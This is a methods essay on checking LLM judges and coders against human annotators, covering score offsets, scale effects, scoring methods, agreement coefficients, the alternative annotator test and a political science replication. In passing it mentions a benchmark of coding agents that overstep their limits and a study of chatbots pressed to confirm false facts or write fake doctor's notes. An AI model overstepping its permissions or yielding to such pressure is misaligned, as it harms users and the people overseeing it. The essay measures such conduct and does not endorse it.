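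A model with no average offset can still be far off on single texts. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini grade German law exam solutions out of 100. On 30 human-written solutions, its scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of three blind reviewers. The mean difference was −0.01, but the mean absolute error was 10.8 points. The differences had a standard deviation of 13.4, so the limits of agreement are about 26 points either side of zero. A solution that the reviewers scored at 55 could plausibly get anything from 29 to 81 from the model.

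Much of that spread arises because law exams are hard to grade. The highest and lowest of the three reviewers' scores were 23.9 points apart on average. By a rough calculation, a fourth reviewer's differences from the average of the other three would have a standard deviation of about 16, slightly more than the model's. GPT-5.4-mini may therefore be about as good as one more reviewer, but neither the model nor a single reviewer should decide alone whether a student near the pass mark of 50 passes.

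### Adding an agreement test to the threshold

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 answers from AI question-answering systems. The models marked the answers by comparing them with reference answers, and three trained annotators marked each one 0, 0.5 or 1. In the first step, 36 models reached an r of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average. The researchers then calculated Cohen's kappa between each model and each annotator. A model passed if its kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the annotators' kappa with one another, which averaged 0.801. Twenty-seven of the 36 models passed.

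Han and colleagues conclude that a correlation is not enough to validate a model. This is mathematically correct, and they illustrate it with an imagined judge that is always 0.3 points too harsh and has an r of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. Their data support the conclusion less well. The nine models that failed the second step, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, had the nine lowest correlations of the 36, between 0.800 and 0.823. The models that passed all had an r of at least 0.826, so raising the threshold for r to 0.825 would have selected the same 27 models.

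None of the 54 models combined a high correlation with poor agreement. One likely reason is that a model with a reference answer and only three possible marks has little room to mark consistently too high or too low. A model that rates negativity from 0 to 100 has much more room, so the close match between r and kappa in this study probably doesn't carry over to such scales.

### Scores that bunch on a few numbers

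Models asked to score texts on a numeric scale often use only a few of its numbers. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on three sets of American political texts. On a scale from 1 to 9, the models scored 334 survey answers for fear of immigration, 935 campaign advertisements for negativity and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings for grandstanding. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either 1 or 8. The reference scores, derived from people's comparisons of pairs of texts, were distributed quite differently, and the models' distributions also differed from one another.

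On a 0-to-100 scale, models tend to choose multiples of 5 or 10. A plausible cause is that these numbers appear more often in the models' training text. In one large training corpus, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for 24 or 26 percent.

Bunching lowers a rank correlation very little. On the advertisements, with no examples in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B reached similar Spearman correlations, 0.91 and 0.89. But Llama's root mean squared error was more than twice Qwen's, at 0.29 against 0.13 on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This measure resembles the mean absolute error but gives more weight to large misses.

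These are older models, but the numbers on the scale also affect newer models' scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 different scales, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, and converted all the scores to 0–100. On the other scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale. In a further test, 16.0% differed by that much on a scale from 6 to 7, and 81.5% on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. The model probably gives good answers a round 7, which is the top of the first scale but only 80% of the way up the second.

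A researcher can therefore create an offset just by choosing a scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its length or whether it included negative numbers, moved scores by about a tenth of the range and moved about 20% of texts between low, middle and high (29% to 40% for toxicity). The models seem to have taken 0 to mean "not toxic" even on scales such as −5 to 5, where 0 is the midpoint, and they rated many more texts high on those scales than on scales without negative numbers. When a quality has no opposite, Jo and colleagues recommend scales that start from its absence. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared absolute agreement across grading scales and found that models and people agreed best on 0 to 5.

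### Four ways to get a score

Licht and colleagues also compared four scoring methods. The simplest is direct scoring, in which the researcher asks the model for a number and uses it.

Probability-weighted scoring uses the same prompt but averages the possible answers, weighting each by the probability that the model assigns to it. If the model assigns 10% to 5, 60% to 6 and 30% to 7, the score is 0.1 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.2. Direct scoring would return 6. The weighting separates texts that would otherwise share a score.

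In pairwise comparison, the model sees two texts and picks, for instance, the more negative one. The researcher then converts many of these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that text i beats text j with probability e^zᵢ / (e^zᵢ + e^zⱼ), where zᵢ and zⱼ are the scores to estimate. A text that scores one unit higher than another should win about 73% of the time.

The fourth method, fine-tuning, means training a smaller model further on pairs of texts that people have already compared. The trained model then scores each text on its own.

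Direct scoring did worst. Pairwise comparison improved on it. Weighting also improved on it for nearly all models on the advertisements and hearings, and for most models on the survey answers. The table compares the other three methods. Each cell gives the Spearman correlation with the reference scores (higher is better), then the root mean squared error (lower is better).

| Method | Fear of immigration | Negativity of advertisements | Grandstanding |
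|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison, Qwen 2.5 72B with five examples | 0.84; 0.16 | 0.87; 0.19 | 0.56; 0.19 |
| Probability-weighted scoring, same model and number of examples | 0.87; 0.20 | 0.92; 0.17 | 0.66; 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning, DeBERTa-v3-large on 2,000 pairs | 0.89; 0.19 | 0.89; 0.19 | 0.73; 0.22 |

For this model, weighted scoring ranked the texts better than pairwise comparison on all three sets, but its errors were larger on two of them. Pairwise comparison may have had an advantage on error size because the reference scores also came from pairwise choices and the Bradley–Terry model. DeBERTa, which is far smaller than Qwen, did about as well as the best prompted models or better, and was clearly better at ranking statements for grandstanding.

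The methods also differ in what they require. The 935 advertisements form 436,645 pairs, so pairwise comparison is practical only on a sample, and Licht and colleagues used the 9,489 pairs that people had judged. Weighted scoring needs the model's probabilities, which commercial providers often withhold or reveal only in part. For over 90% of texts, the list of probabilities returned for GPT-4o lacked at least one of the nine possible scores. Weighting also does little when the model puts nearly all the probability on one score, which is why Llama 3.3 70B's scores stayed bunched. Fine-tuning needs perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 labelled pairs, more than many projects have.

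### When a correlation is enough

A researcher who wants to find the 100 most negative articles for close reading only needs the articles in the right order, so a rank correlation is the appropriate check. Licht and colleagues accept even Llama's bunched scores for this purpose. But a model that gives most advertisements a 1 or an 8 can't order the advertisements that share a score.

A high correlation is also mostly sufficient when the scores serve as a predictor, for example in a regression of newspaper sales on negativity. If the language model's scores are off by a constant, only the intercept changes. If the language model compresses the scale by half, the estimated effect of one point doubles, but the statistical significance and the share of variation explained stay the same. However, the researcher can't interpret that estimate as the effect of one point on the experts' scale.

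Counts based on a cut-off are very sensitive to a constant offset in the model's scores. Suppose the true negativity scores of a newspaper's articles are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and the researcher counts articles above 70 as highly negative. The correct share is 9%. A model that scored every article ten points too high would correlate perfectly with the true scores but report 25%.

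Nagl and colleagues had six LLM judges grade exam solutions by 12 AI systems, and found that the judges ranked the systems similarly but passed very different shares of the solutions. The other five judges' rankings correlated with the main judge's at 0.92 to 0.97, but the share of solutions at or above the pass mark ranged from 58% with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge to 88% with Qwen3.5-397B. A paper could report either pass rate and cite nearly the same ranking as evidence that its judge was sound.

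An offset in a model's scores also shifts their average by the same amount. A researcher therefore can't compare a model's average for this year's articles with the average of human codes from the 1990s, or switch models halfway through a corpus, without first checking for an offset.

A constant offset is easy to remove. The researcher estimates the mean difference on some human-coded texts, subtracts it from all the model's scores and checks the result on the held-out set. If the model also compresses the scale, a regression of the expert scores on the model's scores corrects both errors.

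Subtracting a single offset fails when the offset varies between groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exam solutions written by people 6.8 points higher than the reviewers did on average, and those written by AI systems 18.2 points higher. Subtracting 6.8 from every score would leave the AI systems with an advantage of more than 11 points that the reviewers had not given them. The researcher therefore needs to estimate the offset separately in each group that the study will compare, with enough texts in each. GPT-5.4-mini's offset of −0.01, estimated from 30 solutions, is uncertain by about five points in either direction.

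## Agreement corrected for chance

Many codebooks ask for a category instead of a numerical score, so there is no offset to measure. The simplest comparison for categories is percent agreement, the share of texts to which the model and the human gave the same code. Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it can be high just because one code is much more common than the others. If people mark 10 out of 100 texts as positive and the rest as negative, a program that marks every text as negative agrees with them on 90%.

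Researchers therefore report coefficients that correct for agreement expected by chance. These coefficients differ in how they define chance and in the kinds of code they suit.

### A coefficient for each kind of code

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two coders who sort the same texts into unordered categories:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of texts on which the coders agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree if each used the categories as often as before but assigned them to texts at random. Suppose a model and a person each mark half of 100 texts positive and the other half negative, and they agree on 90. At random, they would agree on positive for 25% of texts and on negative for another 25%, so Pe is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Kappa is negative if the coders agree less often than chance would predict.

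Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, which is too strict for ranked categories. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On the rubric that scores students' goals 0, 1 or 2, a one-point difference earns half credit with linear weights and three quarters with quadratic weights, while a two-point difference earns nothing. The formula is the same, except that Po and Pe include the partial credit. For example, two coders might each give a 0 to 30 goals, a 1 to 40 and a 2 to 30, matching on 68 of the 100 goals and differing by one point on the rest. Plain kappa would then be 0.52, linear kappa 0.62 and quadratic kappa 0.73.

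Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two codes, so alpha works for unordered categories, ranks and numbers. It also works with any number of coders and when some codes are missing. In an example from *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five people judged from 40 newspaper articles how likely a political challenger was to win, using a four-point scale. About a fifth of the judgments were missing. Most disagreements were by only one point, so alpha was higher when the ratings were treated as ranks (0.76) than as unordered categories (0.48).

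A model's raw agreement with people can also look much stronger than its agreement corrected for chance. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from people and several older models, on a scale from 1 to 3, of how well the parts of AI-written summaries fitted together. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the human ratings 79% of the time, but its alpha was 0.39 when the ratings were treated as unordered categories and 0.60 when they were treated as ranks.

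The usual coefficient for continuous scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than from differences between raters or random error. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, lists six versions, and two differences between them matter most here. First, absolute-agreement versions, like Lin's coefficient, count a constant offset between raters as error, while consistency versions ignore it. Second, some versions describe one rater and others describe the average of several. An "ICC = 0.71" reported without the version may describe the average of three raters whose individual ICC is only 0.45.

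### Rare categories

Now suppose that the model and the person still agree on 90 of 100 texts, but each marks only ten as positive, five of which the other also marks. Two coders who each marked 10% of texts as positive at random would agree on 82% of all texts (1% both yes, 81% both no). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, down from 0.80, although the number of disagreements hasn't changed.

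This happens often in real coding. Four of the political science studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated had fewer than 14% positive labels, and in all four the human coders agreed on more than 85% of labels but had an alpha below 0.45.

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti named this the kappa paradox in 1990, and statisticians still disagree about whether it is a flaw. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out one objection to kappa. Coders may answer "no" to most texts because they correctly see that most are negative, but kappa counts much of this agreement as luck, as if coders were always guessing.

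Critics of kappa often turn to one of two alternatives. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement for two categories at 50% however the coders label the texts, so PABAK equals 2 × Po − 1. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of texts that the two coders mark as positive, so the estimate shrinks as the category gets rarer. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa and AC1 against the frequency of a category and finds AC1 much more stable.

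Stability is not obviously a virtue, however. The table gives the coefficients for four sets of 100 texts, all with 90% agreement. (F1, in the last column, measures how well the model's positives match the human's.)

| Case | Both yes | Both no | Only model yes | Only human yes | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common category | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
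| Rare category | 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Rare, model marks too many | 5 | 85 | 10 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Model always answers no | 0 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

The program that always answers "no" has the highest AC1 in the table, 0.89, even though it finds none of the rare texts. Researchers therefore can't use AC1 to tell whether a model can find those texts.

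A low kappa also reflects a real difficulty with rare categories. Suppose a model finds 90% of the texts that people mark as positive and wrongly marks 10% of the others. Kappa is then 0.80 if half the texts are positive, 0.59 if 10% are, and 0.14 if 1% are. At 1%, the model is less useful because its errors on the many negatives outnumber the few real positives, and about 11 of every 12 texts it marks as positive are mistakes.

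In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled steps, such as forming or testing a hypothesis, and the links between them in records of AI agents doing scientific tasks. Three domain experts independently reviewed these annotations for 25 records. Averaged over six pairwise comparisons, the experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067 and a PABAK of 0.853. The researchers rely on PABAK and conclude that disagreements were rare.

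High raw agreement between the experts supports the paper's main claim that they found nearly all of the model's annotations acceptable, but it doesn't show that they agreed on which ones were wrong. One pair agreed on 98.8% of 415 step labels with a kappa of −0.006. These figures are only possible if one expert rejected two labels, the other rejected three, and they rejected none of the same labels. The sample therefore can't reliably show what kind of mistake the model makes.

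In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the agents had committed several kinds of violation. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for violations in reading files and 0.37 for violations in following instructions. For two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred, kappa was −0.01 and −0.02. The paper attributes the negative values to the kappa paradox. That may well be right, but there were too few of these violations to tell whether the judge would catch one, despite the high raw agreement.

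Ranked codes can have the same problem if nearly all of them fall on one value. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports that ratings of the form of summaries were identical 78.6% of the time and never more than one point apart, yet weighted kappa was −0.11 with either set of weights. When every item gets the same code, the coefficient can't measure agreement beyond chance. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, for example, had perfect agreement on whether papers reported annotators' political orientation because none of the papers in the sample did.

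### The direction of errors

In the third row of the table, the model and the person agree on five positives, and all ten disagreements are texts that only the model marked. The model marked 15% of the texts as positive and the person marked 5%. Using the model's codes in a study would triple the category's estimated frequency, yet kappa is 0.46, slightly higher than the 0.44 in the row where the errors balance out.

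Kappa rises because Pe depends on how often each coder uses each category. If one coder says yes to 15% of texts and the other to 5%, they would agree by chance on slightly fewer texts than if both said yes to 10%, so the same 90% agreement gives a higher kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* discusses this as another of the paradoxes Feinstein and Cicchetti described. Hayes and Krippendorff's main objection to kappa is also that systematic disagreement, which is evidence of unreliability, can raise the coefficient.

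Alpha avoids this by calculating chance from both coders' codes pooled together, and is 0.45 in both rows. (James describes alpha for two coders and unordered categories as equivalent to Cohen's kappa, but Hayes and Krippendorff point out that it is nearly equal to an older coefficient, Scott's pi, which also pools the codes.) Still, neither alpha nor kappa shows the direction of the errors. Both would be unchanged if the human had marked the ten extra texts and the model had missed them.

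Precision and recall, calculated against the human codes as the standard, do reveal it. Precision is the share of the model's positives that the human also marked, and recall is the share of the human's positives that the model found. Both are 50% in the row with balanced errors. In the row where the model marks too many texts, precision is 33% and recall is 100%.

F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

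The F1 score between two coders is twice the number of positives they share, divided by the sum of the positives each one marked. Texts that both coded "no" don't count, so a large number of easy negatives can't inflate it. F1 therefore suits tasks such as marking the names in a text, where nobody can count the passages that both coders left unmarked.

But F1 is 0.50 in both of these rows, so, like kappa, it doesn't show the direction of errors. A paper should therefore report precision and recall separately. F1 is also not corrected for chance. A program that answers "yes" to everything has an F1 of 0.67 if half the texts are positive and 0.18 if 10% are. For more than two categories, researchers often report macro-F1, the plain average of each category's F1, which gives a rare category as much weight as a common one.

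Recall is hard to measure when positives are rare, so some studies oversample them, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) looked for strong claims about group identity in posts by AI agents. Its main coder, an LLM, found such claims in 5.7% of posts, and half of the validation sample came from those posts. Kappa between this coder and another LLM was 0.37. Recall can be much higher in such a sample than in the corpus.

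Suppose a model marks 1,000 of 10,000 texts as positive, and a person codes 50 of these and 50 of the rest. The person confirms 40 of the model's 50 positives and finds two positives among the other 50. In the sample, recall is 40 out of 42, or 95%. But each of the 50 texts marked negative represents 180 texts in the corpus, so the two misses imply that the model missed about 360 positives, compared with 800 that it found. The estimated recall in the corpus is therefore about 69%, though this is very rough because it depends on only two texts.

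### Where the cut-offs come from

Papers often interpret kappa using the labels from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977): slight up to 0.20, fair to 0.40, moderate to 0.60, substantial to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch introduced the labels to discuss one example, in which a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans reviewed the same patients' records and rated how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, with kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered no evidence that a kappa of 0.61 is good enough for any purpose.

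Krippendorff's cut-offs come from content analysis and are stricter. In a 1980 textbook he suggested relying on variables with agreement above 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.80. He later wrote that even 0.80 was "a pretty low standard". Other researchers are less cautious. Bedemariam and colleagues call anything from 0.67 to 0.80 acceptable. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as one industry standard for strong agreement, though it notes in a footnote that many texts argue for 0.80. A kappa of 0.70 can therefore be "substantial", above the minimum, good enough only for tentative conclusions, or a failure, depending on which convention the author cites.

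None of these cut-offs transfers well between tasks. The same model with the same error rates passes 0.80 if half the texts are positive but fails every cut-off if 1% are. Changing only the weights moved agreement in the example with students' goals from "moderate" to "substantial". In Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper example, treating the scale as ranks raised alpha from 0.48, which fails, to 0.76, which allows tentative conclusions.

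How much agreement is enough also depends on the use, according to the textbook page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*. A researcher who uses the model to pick out texts for a person to reread can accept low precision if recall is high. A researcher who wants to report how common a category is needs the model's false positives and misses to be about equal in number, which kappa doesn't test. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) tries to tie its thresholds to a use by defining them by how far an LLM could replace a human coder. This is a more sensible basis for thresholds than adjectives, but the thresholds still shift with the frequency of the category.

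### What a report should contain

The most useful thing a paper can print is the full table of model codes against human codes. For a yes/no category, the table has only four numbers, and a reader can calculate every coefficient above from them. With more categories, the table also shows which ones the model confuses. The paper should say how the researchers chose the coded texts and, if they oversampled positives, give results reweighted to match the corpus. It should also report results for each category, since an average can be misleading. The four kappas in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* average 0.30, but the judge was excellent on the file-reading category, and its performance on the rare categories is unknown.

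Every coefficient needs a confidence interval. For the balanced example with 100 texts, the interval around the kappa of 0.80 is about 0.68 to 0.92. For the rare category, the interval around 0.44 is about 0.16 to 0.73, which covers four of Landis and Koch's labels. A significance test against zero can't replace the interval, because coders who have read the same codebook will nearly always do better than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend estimating the probability that the true value falls below the researcher's required minimum. In their newspaper example, that probability was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for a minimum of 0.80.

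Researchers can choose a sample size that suits the rare category. Krippendorff advises including enough texts for each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. If both coders mark 10% of texts as positive, they agree on a positive by chance in one text out of 100, so the sample needs about 500 texts. Most validation samples are far smaller.

The coefficient should come from codes that people assigned independently, before any discussion, and the paper should name the exact version, such as "quadratic weighted kappa" or "ICC, absolute agreement, single rater". Kunilovskaya and colleagues argue that papers should document machine coding as carefully as human coding, including the exact model and version, the prompt and decision rules, the sampling settings and how the researchers handled long texts. Without these details, readers can't tell which configuration the reported kappa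 describes.

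## Human disagreement as the yardstick

An alpha of 0.45 between a model and a person can be poor or good, depending on how well people agree on the same task. Nakamura and two colleagues each applied 14 codebooks, using a different set of 100 texts for each codebook. They agreed at 0.87 on negative campaigning in election messages, so a model at 0.45 would agree with them much less than another person would. They agreed at only 0.22 on smoking-ban enforcement in newspaper paragraphs, so a model at 0.45 with each of them would agree with them more than they agreed with one another. On emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches, their alpha was −0.02, slightly below chance.

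Researchers compare model-human agreement with human-human agreement on the same texts. Reporting both coefficients helps, but readers still have to judge whether the difference is just sampling error and how much worse than a person a model can acceptably be. Han and colleagues, for instance, accept a model's kappa up to one standard deviation below the annotators' own.

### The alternative annotator test

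Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that addresses both problems and gives a yes-or-no result. The researcher leaves out one human coder and checks whether the model or that coder agrees more closely with the others.

Suppose experts A, B and C and a model each code 100 texts as yes or no. The researcher leaves out C and checks, for each text, whether the model or C agrees with more of the remaining experts. The one that does wins the text, and equal agreement is a tie. (For numerical scores, she compares how close each is to the remaining experts' scores.) With yes/no codes, every text on which A and B disagree is a tie, since any answer matches exactly one of them. The model or C can therefore win only texts on which A and B agree.

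Suppose the model and C tie on 80 of 100 texts, C is closer on 12 and the model is closer on 8. Calderon and colleagues count a tie in favour of both, so the model is at least as close as C on 88% of texts, and C is at least as close as the model on 92%. They call these figures advantage probabilities.

The model is slightly worse here, but it is also much cheaper than an expert. The researcher therefore subtracts a margin, ε, from the human's figure. With ε = 0.2, the model has to beat 0.72 instead of 0.92. A paired t-test checks whether it does so by more than chance would explain:

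t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d̄ = 0.04 is the human's advantage probability minus the model's, s = 0.45 is the standard deviation of that difference across texts, and n is the number of texts. This gives t = −3.6 and a p-value of about 0.0003, so the model wins against C.

The researcher then repeats the comparison with A left out, and again with B left out. Three tests give the model three chances to win by luck, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins at 5% or less. The correction works even when the tests depend on one another, as these do because each expert's codes appear in all three. With three experts, a single win requires a p-value below about 0.009, while three wins require all three p-values below about 0.027.

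The winning rate is the share of expert coders the model beats. A model passes at 0.5 or more, so with three coders it must beat at least two. Since the winning rate can then take only four values, Calderon and colleagues compare models by their average advantage probability instead. They prove that a model scores a perfect 1 on that measure if it always gives the coders' majority code, or their mean for numerical scores. If all the coders make the same mistake, a model has to make it too to get a perfect score.

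Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three coders, because with two, only one is left to serve as the reference. The t-test needs at least 30 texts to be valid. In the paper's data, 50 to 100 texts were usually enough with a margin of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with a margin of 0.1.

A pass means that the model is an acceptable substitute for one coder. A project that had planned to use the majority vote of three coders would still get worse labels by replacing all three with the model, because a majority vote is less noisy than any single coder.

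### What the margin assumes

Without a margin, a model has to be significantly better than the person it replaces, so a model that is exactly as good will nearly always fail. Adding a margin allows a worse model to pass. Ties cancel out in the subtraction, so at ε = 0.2 a model can lose up to 20 more texts in every 100 than it wins and still pass.

The choice of margin can decide the result. In the example with C, the model wins 8 texts and loses 12. It passes the test against C easily with a margin of 0.2 but fails with a margin of 0.1, where the p-value is 0.09. Calderon and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data. With margins above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and with margins below 0.05, nearly every model failed.

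Calderon and colleagues suggest letting the model fall behind human coders by a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled coders such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, because a model saves more money when it replaces someone expensive. That assumes a researcher can trade money for accuracy at a known rate. The rule makes sense for someone who could not afford experts for the whole corpus anyway. But wrong codes do the same damage to a regression whatever the replaced coders would have cost, and the rule lets the model fall furthest behind the people whose codes are best. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin the researcher can justify, and they list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons. A researcher should at least choose the margin before seeing the results and show what happens with a smaller one.

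The margin also doesn't depend on the direction of the model's errors. A model can pass and still overestimate how common the category is if all the texts it loses are ones it wrongly marked as positive.

### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Gemini 1.5, and small open models from Meta and Mistral. The open models can't process images, so only the other four did the two image tasks. The table shows results for prompts without examples. Human agreement is the share of matching codes for tasks with categories and the average Pearson correlation between coders for tasks with scores.

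| Task | Coders | Human agreement | Margin | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two words (16 categories) | 8 crowd | 33% | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support in chatbot replies to queer youth | 4 expert | 69% | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | 3 expert | 66% | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled | 79% | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowd | 86% | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
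| Quality of summaries, 1–5 | 3 expert | r = 0.74 | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts, 1–5 | 13 skilled | r = 0.41 | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Star rating of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd | r = 0.67 | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions (images) | 6 skilled | r = 0.77 | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Describing abstract shapes (images) | 50 crowd | free text | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

The models passed in 25 of 56 cases. When the prompt included four scored examples, two models also passed the summary task, so the chatbot conversations were the only task that no model passed.

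Judging GPT-4o by raw agreement would have led to very different conclusions. It passed on the word pairs despite matching the majority code on only 38% of them, because the crowd workers rarely agreed with one another either. It failed on the chatbot comparisons, although it matched the majority on 68% of them.

Results also varied within a dataset. On the skin lesions, every model passed for features involving colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. On the replies to queer youth, all the models passed for sensitivity and all failed on four of the other nine qualities. A researcher with several codes therefore needs to run the test on each one.

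The summaries show a weakness of the test. Mistral's model had the highest average advantage probability, but its scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.12. People had given 89% of the summaries a 5 for factual consistency, and only Mistral's model gave 5s about as often. The program that always answers "no" gets a high AC1 for the same reason. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to texts with rare scores.

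### How weak coders lower the bar

Careless human coding lowers the standard a model has to meet. In simulations, Calderon and colleagues found that when people agreed at a kappa of 0.4 or less, a model passed more easily as the number of categories grew, because the model and the left-out person often both failed to match the other coders and so tied. They recommend always reporting human-human agreement and using a margin of 0.1 or less when that agreement is low.

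Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, ran the test twice on the same model codes and got different results. The study examined how 60 chatbots behave when a user keeps pushing them, for example to confirm a false fact or write a fake doctor's note. Six models coded the transcripts for 17 kinds of behaviour, such as warning the user or naming the user's feelings. Parikh and two students, who had about 45 minutes of training, coded 50 transcripts and agreed at an alpha of 0.46. With a margin of 0.1, four of the six models passed, and each of the four beat all three people.

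Parikh then reviewed the disputed codes and corrected all three people's codes under one set of written rules. Human alpha rose to 0.79, and no single model passed any more, although the majority vote of the six models still beat two of the three people. The models' codes had not changed, but they failed because each left-out person now agreed much more closely with the other two. The correction was hardly biased against the models, since 112 of the 113 codes that Parikh accepted had been proposed by at least three of them. The corrected codes probably set the bar too high, because much of the new agreement reflects one person's rulings, while the original codes probably set it too low.

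### Fourteen political science studies

The main comparison by Nakamura and colleagues covers many more tasks of the kind social scientists code, but it has no margin or pass mark. They took 13 studies from three leading political science journals and added one on whether speakers at the United Nations present climate change as a security threat, which they expected to be hard for models. From each study they chose one yes/no concept and drew 100 texts at random. The three authors, all PhD students in political science, and 13 models then coded the texts with the same codebook. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

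They split the studies into the seven with higher human agreement and the seven with lower.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human-human alpha | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Model-human alpha, all models except Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' agreement with one person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models' agreement with one person when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
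| Chance that two random models disagree when the three people agree | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Chance that two random models disagree when the people are split | 25% | 24% |

On the more reliable tasks, the best models agree with people as well as people agree with one another. The paper calls all 12 models equivalent to people, but that is a stretch, because 0.47 is well below 0.61 and an average over seven studies can't settle whether such a gap is real. On the less reliable tasks, the models agree with people slightly better than people agree with one another. That can happen when a model is just less erratic than people, and it isn't much of an achievement when human alpha is 0.28.

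The lower rows of the table show that the texts on which people disagree are largely the ones on which models disagree with people and with other models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or vague rules, and a clearer codebook raised agreement in the one study where they tried it. Some of these texts may instead have a right answer that is hard for both people and models to find. In either case, a researcher shouldn't assume that the model is wrong whenever it differs from a single person. Disagreement among several models is also an easy way to find the texts that people should review. Nakamura and colleagues use it to calculate bounds on estimates when some texts have no single correct code.

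### Limits of the political science comparison

The human coders were the authors, who had a stake in the result and were not experts on all 14 topics. They did not train together, do a practice round or discuss difficult cases. This was deliberate, since people who talk through hard cases learn things that aren't in the codebook and the models never see. But coding teams normally do discuss hard cases, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark "likely understates what a trained coding team would achieve". The study therefore shows that recent models match attentive people who have only read the codebook, but it doesn't establish whether they match a trained team.

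The authors checked their own coding against published human codes, which were available for the same concept in three of the 14 studies, and disagreed with those no more than with one another. They also recruited five political scientists who specialise in the topics of two of the studies. Each coded 20 texts, ten on which the models had largely agreed and ten on which they were most divided. On the first ten, the specialists matched one another 93% of the time and the models 90% of the time. On the other ten, they matched one another 60% of the time and the models 56% of the time, which is close to guessing on a yes/no question. The specialists didn't resolve the hard cases, though this finding rests on very few texts.

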